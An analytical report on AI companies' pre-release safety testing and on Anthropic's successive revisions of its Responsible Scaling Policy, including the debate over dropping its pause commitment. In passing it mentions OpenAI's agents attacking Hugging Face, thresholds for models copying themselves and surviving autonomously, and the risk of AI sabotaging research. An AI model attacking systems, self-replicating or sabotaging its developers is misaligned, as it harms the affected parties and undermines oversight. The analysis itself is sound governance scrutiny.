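Most later models are better described as having gone through openly faster procedures. OpenAI disclosed that METR had seven days for testing and that OpenAI itself had decided not to use direct human red teaming, and Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had refused to give an assessment. A company trying to hide a cut would have left these facts out. Still, when a company publishes a system card on launch day, people learn about a short test too late to object, and companies rarely explain in the card whether the test was short because the launch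 date was fixed.

The reports are also a biased sample, because testers who had enough time have little reason to contact a journalist and confidentiality agreements may keep rushed testers from speaking. Sometimes the launch is delayed rather than the testing shortened, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported of Astra.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. If proven, this would be a clearer example of quiet corner-cutting than any of the launches, but it concerns safeguards during development rather than testing time before a release.

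Both this case and the Raines' could reveal internal documents. For GPT-4o, the most useful would be the testing schedule from before OpenAI settled on 13 May, and any messages in which testers asked for more time. If testers told Altman that a week was too short and he kept the date, the evidence for escalation would be much stronger. If they said a week was enough, the preparedness representative's account would seem roughly accurate.

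## How has Anthropic rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out when it must test its models and how it must protect them. The first took effect in September 2023 and the ninth, version 3.4, in July 2026. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic gives its reasons for most revisions in a changelog and keeps the old versions online.

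### Safety levels and a promise to pause

Version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which at first ranked both models and the safeguards they needed. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at ASL-2. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would be at ASL-3 and need better security and stricter controls on its use. Anthropic postponed defining the tests for ASL-4, but promised to do so by the time it developed an ASL-3 model.

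Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic would stop training larger models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for their level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes one narrow exception, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely.

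Anthropic also set itself a schedule of testing at least every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning early enough that effective compute would have to grow another sixfold before the dangerous ability appeared. If a model with 1 unit of effective compute fell just short of triggering a warning, Anthropic would test again by 4 units, and the ability should not appear before 6.

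### Three days late

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.0 on 15 October 2024. It also reviewed its first year under the old policy and admitted four lapses, which the policy's update page still lists (Anthropic, 2026).

| Old requirement | What Anthropic had done | What version 2.0 required |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Finished its latest tests three days late | Test every six months |
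| Use specified placeholder tasks to test autonomy | Used other tasks, which it thought better, without first updating the policy | No fixed list of tests; Anthropic must argue that a model is far enough below the threshold |
| Draw out the model's full abilities | Left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step | Match the effort that an adversary would be likely to make |
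| Leave a sixfold buffer | Ran tests in one domain that were not designed to establish it | Give informal estimates of how further scaling would affect results |

The first row shows a lab missing a target and then loosening it. A week's grace would have covered the three-day delay, but Anthropic doubled the interval between tests to six months. It explained that the extra days had let its teams draw more out of the models, and that the short interval had pushed them to test often rather than thoroughly. This is believable, given how deadlines seem to have affected drug reviewers and programmers. The drawback is that a model can accumulate six months of improvements, such as better tools and prompting, before a new test is due.

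The longer interval was an honest revision, because Anthropic announced and explained it before the next tests were due. Anthropic was less open about the missed deadline. It disclosed the breach only when it disclosed that it had dropped the rule, and it was Anthropic itself that judged the lapses to have posed minimal risk.

The sixfold buffer was meant to stop a model from reaching a threshold between two tests. Anthropic dropped it because nobody could measure it with confidence. The company was right to abandon a number it could not support, but a model could still reach a threshold between tests.

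Version 2.0 also tightened some commitments and loosened others. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, required written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and strengthened internal oversight. But it made its ASL-3 safeguards less specific and eased them for internal use and trusted users. It also stopped promising that ASL-2 security would protect against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own had previously triggered ASL-3. Under the new version, it prompted only further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that ability, at the level it had first set, was dangerous enough to require ASL-3.

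Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had also broadened its emergency exception, a change the changelog does not mention. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. An ordinary competitor could meet that condition, with no bad actor and no imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. By the standard Zhu used to judge disclosure, a person who read only the changelog would have missed one of the most important loosenings in the document.

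### The weeks before ASL-3

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could significantly help a novice make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it could not rule this out. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise. The company therefore added classifiers to block dangerous answers and tightened security against theft, so the if-then commitment worked roughly as intended on a commercial model.

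Anthropic had revised the policy twice in the two months before. Version 2.1, dated 31 March, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise would have come due within 52 days, because Anthropic was about to put a model under ASL-3 protections.

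The practical loss was smaller than the timing suggests. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and it split its AI research threshold into two levels. It also still had to check that a model did not need ASL-4 before releasing it under ASL-3. But a model that failed this check would have needed ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet specified.

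Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the ASL-3 activation. Until then, ASL-3 security had to stop all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 widened this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for or coerced by a state. Anthropic described the change on its update page as a minor revision to a footnote.

Anthropic argued that a catastrophe from weapons would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a way around the safeguards that works for almost any request) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at the automated research threshold was sabotage by the AI itself. The first argument is the weakest, because an insider who put the weights online would also give many people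 an unguarded model. Anthropic could reasonably reply that such a leak was less likely than a jailbreak, but the rule had also covered unlikely events.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected at the time that Anthropic had quietly lowered the bar at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirements. He also pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered. The timing may have another explanation: a company reads its standard most closely just before it has to certify compliance, and only then notices which clauses it cannot justify. If an internal security assessment from April or early May showed that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, Greenblatt's explanation would be very hard to reject.

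Anthropic made the change publicly and explained why before the rule first applied, so it was an honest revision rather than corner-cutting. However, critics had only eight days to notice the amended footnote, which is very little time.

### The 2026 rewrite

By early 2026 Anthropic was approaching another threshold. Version 2.2 required an "affirmative case", a document explaining how the company had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels, for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

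Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped that threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows how this changed the requirements for future models.

| Ability | Required under version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Recommended for the industry in version 3.0 |
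|---|---|---|---|
| Doing an entry-level AI researcher's job | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security; probably an affirmative case | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attacks on its own safeguards, Risk Reports | A strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely; security that would probably have to resist capable states |
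| Helping moderately resourced expert teams make new kinds of weapon | ASL-4 safeguards expected | ASL-3 protections or better, applied to more uses | The same kind of argument and roughly the same security |

Anthropic gave a collective-action argument for the change. It said that if one developer pauses to put safeguards in place while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development and the one that paused loses its influence. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

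Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that the prospect of very expensive safeguards, or a pause, gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. There is some evidence for this argument, because the loan officers whom McNamara and colleagues studied responded to a similar incentive. Attaching less demanding requirements to a threshold should produce more honest declarations, but each declaration then does less to reduce the risk.

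The pause commitment was the most prominent commitment that Anthropic dropped. Critics, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's risk categories, along with references to cyber operations, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the new version. The policy had only ever listed cyber operations for further assessment, but their removal looks odd in hindsight because the most serious AI incidents of the following summer involved hacking.

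Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in force. It also took on new duties, including a public roadmap of safety goals and a new risk category for models in a position to sabotage a company's work. The most substantial new duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the report covers all of Anthropic's public models and its riskier internal ones, gives an overall level of risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the risk anyway.

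METR, an outside reviewer, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

### When would Anthropic still have to wait?

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains the promises that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which in practice means models past the threshold for automated AI research.

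| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
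| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The lead clause limits its own effect. If a lab is six months ahead and stops for safety, its obligation ends after some months, when it is no longer significantly ahead. The clause could be valuable, but it only commits Anthropic to using its lead for safety.

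The clause about careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. If four out of five developers had excellent safeguards and the fifth did not, the clause would not require Anthropic to delay. The appendix therefore leaves out the case in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic worries about this case in its argument for version 3.0, so the omission is deliberate. It is also by far the most likely case. Amodei has described American frontier labs as rarely more than a few months apart, and after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would have struggled to provide strong evidence that its risks were contained.

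Williams and Freund say the new policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with a high standard, which it could lower if its competitors were lax. It now begins with a lower standard and raises it if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are careful. The two policies could lead to similar decisions given perfect information, but they differ a great deal when information is poor, because a lab that cannot tell what its rivals are doing keeps the high standard under the old policy and the lower one under the new. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

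### Four revisions in fourteen weeks

Anthropic revised version 3.0 of the policy four times between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes concerned when a model counts as dangerous and who can see the evidence.

The threshold for automated research changed twice. In February, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.1, the threshold was crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress was twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In the second case, the speedup also had to be plausibly due in large part to automation, so that the trend could accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year on some measure,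 they would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) set a stricter test for the second route. The pace of progress must now also be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Further acceleration must seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible.

Suppose that models would gain 5 points a year on some index without AI's help, that their fastest sustained gain before AI helped was 8 points a year, and that they now gain 12 points a year. That progress would have passed that part of the test under version 3.1, which required 10 points, but it fails under version 3.4, which requires 16.

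Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the onset of runaway self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the overall pace of progress might stay constant, giving no reason to expect such a runaway. This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose. But sabotage could do serious harm to a lab that owed half its progress to AI systems, even if the pace were steady, and version 3.4 addresses that risk in a different part of the policy.

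The old rule may already have applied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Any pace of progress that meets the new test also meets the old one, so it was at least as plausible that the models had crossed the threshold in version 3.1. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low.

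In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to match the threat it had in mind more closely. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists. The lower damage requirement makes the threshold easier to reach and the specialist requirement makes it harder, so the net effect is unclear. Version 3.3 also narrowed the conditions under which Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new model between Risk Reports.

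Version 3.2 made the policy stricter. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and it required Anthropic to brief the trust regularly. Mowshowitz noted in his post *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested such a review of the August 2026 report.

Some changes loosened oversight instead. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report. Version 3.1 requires only that Anthropic solicit comprehensive internal feedback. Anthropic mentions in the changelog that it changed how it uses such feedback, but not whether the requirement became stricter or looser, and it leaves the change out of the announcement on its update page.

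Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could see it; the rest now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material, which is reasonable for a company worried about spies, but fewer people can now notice when a public report leaves out something important. Version 3.4 also lets a report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and lets different outside reviewers examine different sections. It also requires Anthropic to continue its existing practice of disclosing when it has redacted the public version.

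### What did Anthropic activate in November?

On the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its RSP, according to the Swedish site Techkoll in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The report is correct in substance, and the primary evidence is in Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator. Zinner compared three successive versions. On 26 October, Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the automated research threshold. On 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, nine days before trading began, it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met.

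Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what current models had done. The day before, it had judged in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. That provision makes sense, since by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened.

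METR's assessment makes the determination believable. METR assessed Anthropic from mid-August to late October and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was responsible for much of this (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public can therefore see both organizations' conclusions, but little of how either reached them from the data.

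Meeting the threshold this time "activated" the company plans in the table above, some of which Anthropic had already carried out. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, the company finished its automated system for attacking its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic switched on a defined set of safeguards. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically sped up AI research would have required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to stop states from stealing the weights. Anthropic dropped that requirement less than nine months before it declared the threshold met.

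Even so, Anthropic slowed down at the end of November. It paused general releases (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and delayed its next pretraining run. The conditions in Appendix A probably did not require either step. In version 3.1, Anthropic had added a reminder that it could pause whenever it saw fit, which seemed a formality at the time, but the November decisions show that it was willing to do so. They also show a change since 2023, in that Anthropic now chose both the length of the delay and the standard for ending it.

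### Counting the changes

The eight revisions contain 39 changes, counting each changelog item once and adding a few found by comparing the texts or in Williams and Freund's analysis of version 3.0.

| Version | Stricter | Looser | Neutral or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3: AI research threshold; capability and safeguards reports; oversight | 7: test interval; test methods and buffer; self-copying threshold; less specific safeguards; ASL-2 security; trusted users; competitor exception | 2: meaning of "ASL"; arguments in place of fixed tests |
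| 2.1 | 2: state weapons threshold; promise to reconsider thresholds | 1: next level's tests | 1: AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 0 | 1: insiders | 0 |
| 3.0 | 4: Risk Reports; roadmap; sabotage category; matching rivals' better safeguards | 4: pause commitment; future security; entry-level researcher threshold; removed risk categories | 0 |
| 3.1 | 0 | 1: separate internal reviewers | 2: AI research threshold; freedom to pause |
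| 3.2 | 3: trust can request reviews; trust approves reviewers; briefings | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 0 | 1: updates between Risk Reports | 2: new weapons threshold; terminology |
| 3.4 | 1: disclosure of redactions | 3: AI research threshold; access to full reports; coverage date | 1: splitting of outside reviews |
| Total | 13 | 18 | 8 |

Of the 31 changes with a clear direction over three years, 18 (58%) loosened the policy and 13 tightened it. Most of the looser changes (14 of 18) affect what Anthropic must test, what it must protect against, or when it must stop. Most of the stricter ones (8 of 13) affect what it must publish or who oversees it.

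The totals depend on how changes are grouped and classified. Counting the trust's three new powers as one change would cut the stricter column from 13 to 11, and someone else could reasonably classify the less specific safeguards as neutral. The count also gives a new briefing the same weight as the loss of the pause commitment. Relying mainly on the changelog probably biases the count in Anthropic's favor, since Zhu found that labs fail to identify weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones.

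Anthropic loosened the policy at some uncomfortable times. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 came in the two months before the first use of ASL-3, version 3.0 came two weeks after Anthropic admitted it could barely rule out that a threshold had been crossed, and version 3.4 came a week before the date by which METR thought a crossing was plausible. Frequent revision explains part of this pattern, since every day between late February and early July 2026 was within about three weeks of a new version. But it doesn't explain the spring of 2025, when Anthropic revised the policy only twice and both times relaxed a rule that was about to matter.

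A count like this can't show whether Anthropic followed the rules it kept. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company disclosed that month that its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had contained a gap it failed to notice for eleven months. Those classifiers are a central part of the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic had promised to maintain in every version of the policy since it activated them.

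## Was giving up the pause commitment a broken promise?

People who agree on what Anthropic deleted in version 3.0 disagree about whether the company broke its word. The fullest defence came from Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting. He had worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. One of the main critics was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

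Whether the change was wise is a separate question from whether it broke a promise, and Habryka and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to. Mowshowitz quotes Habryka as calling the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreeing that Anthropic was right to abandon it, while insisting that people should hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Karnofsky accepts that many people thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

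### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. More than nine months after activating ASL-3 as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite work that included a large randomised trial. Karnofsky expects labs to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a lab that paused would struggle to persuade others to stop. But the old promise still worked there, because version 2.2 already treated doubt as a reason for caution.

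The company also said that governments had done little. It had hoped that voluntary promises would become a model for law, and California and New York later required safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice goes further because its signatories promise to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but they judge that themselves. Karnofsky wrote that weak political will was already well known by February 2026, so it doesn't explain the timing. I.M.J. McInnis, a reader quoted by Mowshowitz, replied that Dario Amodei could help create the political will by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable.

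Anthropic's remaining reason was that one company could not reach the higher safeguards alone. People generally took the old policy to mean that models past the next thresholds would need protection from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. But Anthropic made the pause commitment for exactly this situation, in which a model is ready before its safeguards. A long wait makes the promise harder to keep, but it justifies dropping it only if waiting would do little good.

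Anthropic's collective-action argument is meant to show that it would:

1. If Anthropic stopped alone, other labs would continue at nearly the same speed.
2. Those labs would take fewer precautions than Anthropic.
3. By staying among the leaders, Anthropic reduces the danger more than it adds to it by speeding up the race.
4. A pause by Anthropic alone would therefore make the world less safe.
5. So Anthropic should not bind itself to one.

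Some evidence suggests that rivals would continue. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, and that by October it considered GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly as good as them at exploiting software flaws. The claim that Anthropic does more good than harm at the frontier is much harder to check. A leading lab's releases set the pace that others try to match, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing its presence helps.

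Even if the premises are true, the old policy already had an exception for careless rivals, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz points out that under version 3.0, Anthropic is willing to reach a dangerous level first. Justifying that requires the stronger claim that careless rivals would soon get there anyway.

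Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception, and he concedes that this would not have been obviously wrong. He rejected the idea partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans. He also expected that nobody would be alarmed when Anthropic invoked the exception, and that other labs would conclude they could drop their own promises once they became inconvenient.

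### Would it help if one lab stopped?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

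Suppose that two labs know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which would be worth at most s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A bigger lead or less enmity would let it be more careful. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can make the race more dangerous and, more surprisingly, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

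If the leader binds itself to full safety (s = 1) whatever its rival does, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader loses, but the chance of disaster falls to about 20% because the follower no longer needs to give up as much safety to win.

Adding a third lab, 0.1 behind the second, reverses the result. With the leader out of the race, the other two race each other, and the second lab's safety level is only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The chance of disaster is 80%, compared with 60% if the leader had kept racing. In this model, one lab's promise helps if the next lab has enough of a lead to be careful, but increases the risk if others are close behind it. If Amodei is right about how close together the American labs are, the three-lab version is the better description. But the model leaves out governments, which might respond to a pause by restraining every lab.

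Critics asked Karnofsky whether Anthropic had signalled that it would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both players would rather hold back together than race each other, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so an enforceable agreement to stop would help both. Karnofsky strongly denied that this described the labs in early 2026, because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If those companies also prefer a race to mutual restraint, they would have no reason to accept such an agreement.

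In the race model's most extreme case, a rival doesn't believe there is any danger and chooses zero safety. Anthropic could then stay ahead only if its own safety level were no higher than its lead, which is 0.2 in the example. If Anthropic stopped, the rival would win with no safeguards.

This is a coherent reason to reject a one-sided promise, but Karnofsky declined to name the companies, so outsiders cannot check it. He also said the situation could change. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Public approval commits them to little, but it makes it harder to assume that no major rival wants restraint.

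### Did the promise distort Anthropic's judgement?

Karnofsky thinks public targets can be good at making an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on protecting models against jailbreaks for ASL-3, a target that was ambitious but achievable. In his account, the ASL-4 targets seemed so remote that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

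He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly and, he thought, done the public little good. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

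The loan officers whom McNamara and colleagues studied gave in to a similar incentive when they classified borrowers by risk. That study measured what the officers did, whereas Karnofsky reports a pressure that he says people resisted. His account is believable because companies rarely gain by admitting that their safety assessments were under pressure, but it also supported a change he wanted.

A bank could keep the consequence and have someone other than the loan officer classify the loan, so the bank study doesn't show that removing the consequence is the best remedy. Anthropic moved towards outside review in version 3.0, but it also removed the pause. The LessWrong user aysja argued that if Anthropic couldn't trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance had failed. The new policy has the same problem because, as Mowshowitz notes,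 Anthropic still decides whether its own argument for safety is strong enough.

### What had Anthropic promised?

Karnofsky argues that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He and METR wanted them to speed up work on safeguards, test practices that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal also let a developer keep scaling if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, provided it told its staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

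The designers' goals don't determine what Anthropic promised. A shop that offers refunds only to attract customers still owes those refunds. The escape clause is better evidence that the promise had limits, but an exception for particular circumstances normally implies that the promise holds in all others.

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Habryka had been asking about an earlier impression that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. He says employees disputed that the company had promised this and contrasted it with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment.

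Most of this evidence is one critic's memory of private conversations, but one example is public. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were very clear, and quoted the policy to prove it. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. That is a fair answer about clarity, but it doesn't explain why he used the word "commits".

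Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, thought critics had taken Hubinger's remark out of context. But he conceded that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they now look. He said this showed poor judgement, including on his part.

Habryka also objects that a company cannot be committed to something it is free to change whenever it likes. He argues that Anthropic either always had that freedom and misled people by calling the policy a commitment, or did not have it and broke the commitment. Karnofsky replies that the revision took a year of hard work, so Anthropic could hardly have changed the policy at will. McInnis is not reassured, because a rule can be inconvenient to change without binding anyone.

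On a middle view, a promise binds a company by making it difficult to go back on its word. Anthropic had to announce the change, defend it and put up with the criticism. Mowshowitz argues that the angry response to version 3.0 was the enforcement mechanism. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a presumption against loosening. That would make it easier for companies to abandon good promises as well as fix bad ones.

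One objection is that people relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary promises when governments might have considered tougher rules. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the claim about regulation, saying the voluntary promises were meant to show lawmakers that such rules could work.

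Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in the claims that people had relied on the pause commitment, but he was surprised by how few people had given specifics about who promised what and who made important plans because of it. Asking for specifics is reasonable, but someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the commitment may not want to say so publicly. Some people probably did rely on the commitment, though nobody knows how many.

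Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense, because it led people to count on a pause and then withdrew the commitment. The revision was also honest, since Anthropic announced it and gave its reasons before any pause was due. Mowshowitz similarly thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argued that breaking them had made future trust and coordination harder. He now reads Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent.

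### Money and sacrifices

Many of the people who defended the change stood to gain from Anthropic's growth. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, and Habryka estimated that the senior employees involved were worth at least tens of millions of dollars each. These interests don't refute their arguments, but they make their word weaker evidence for claims that outsiders cannot check, especially the claim that Anthropic makes the world safer by staying at the frontier. Karpf raised a similar concern about Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, since Amodei headed a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

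The question of Anthropic's sincerity came up again in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine reasons to doubt the company's conduct, including version 3.0 of the RSP and deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei answered on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had improved safety at a commercial cost. One was to hold back Mythos until June, which he thought had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months.

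According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei conceded that the company could have handled three of Calvin's items better, but defended the RSP changes as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices had significant downsides, but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make them.

The Mythos decision is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold a model back without a promise to do so, since most of the delay came after version 3.0. But it doesn't resolve Calvin's complaint about the RSP. People could plan around the old promise, whereas they learn of a voluntary delay only when Anthropic decides on one. The appeal to flexibility doesn't resolve the complaint either, because the purpose of the promise was to give up flexibility.

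In April, Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The pretraining delay announced in November is a weak candidate for such a pause, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may not mind a short delay that the company chooses, but that is little evidence of how they would react to a pause of several years.

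### Time inconsistency

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a plan can be the best one available when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, a problem called time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain. It should announce that it will never build flood defences there. But if people build houses anyway, the government will want to protect them. People who foresee this will ignore the announcement.

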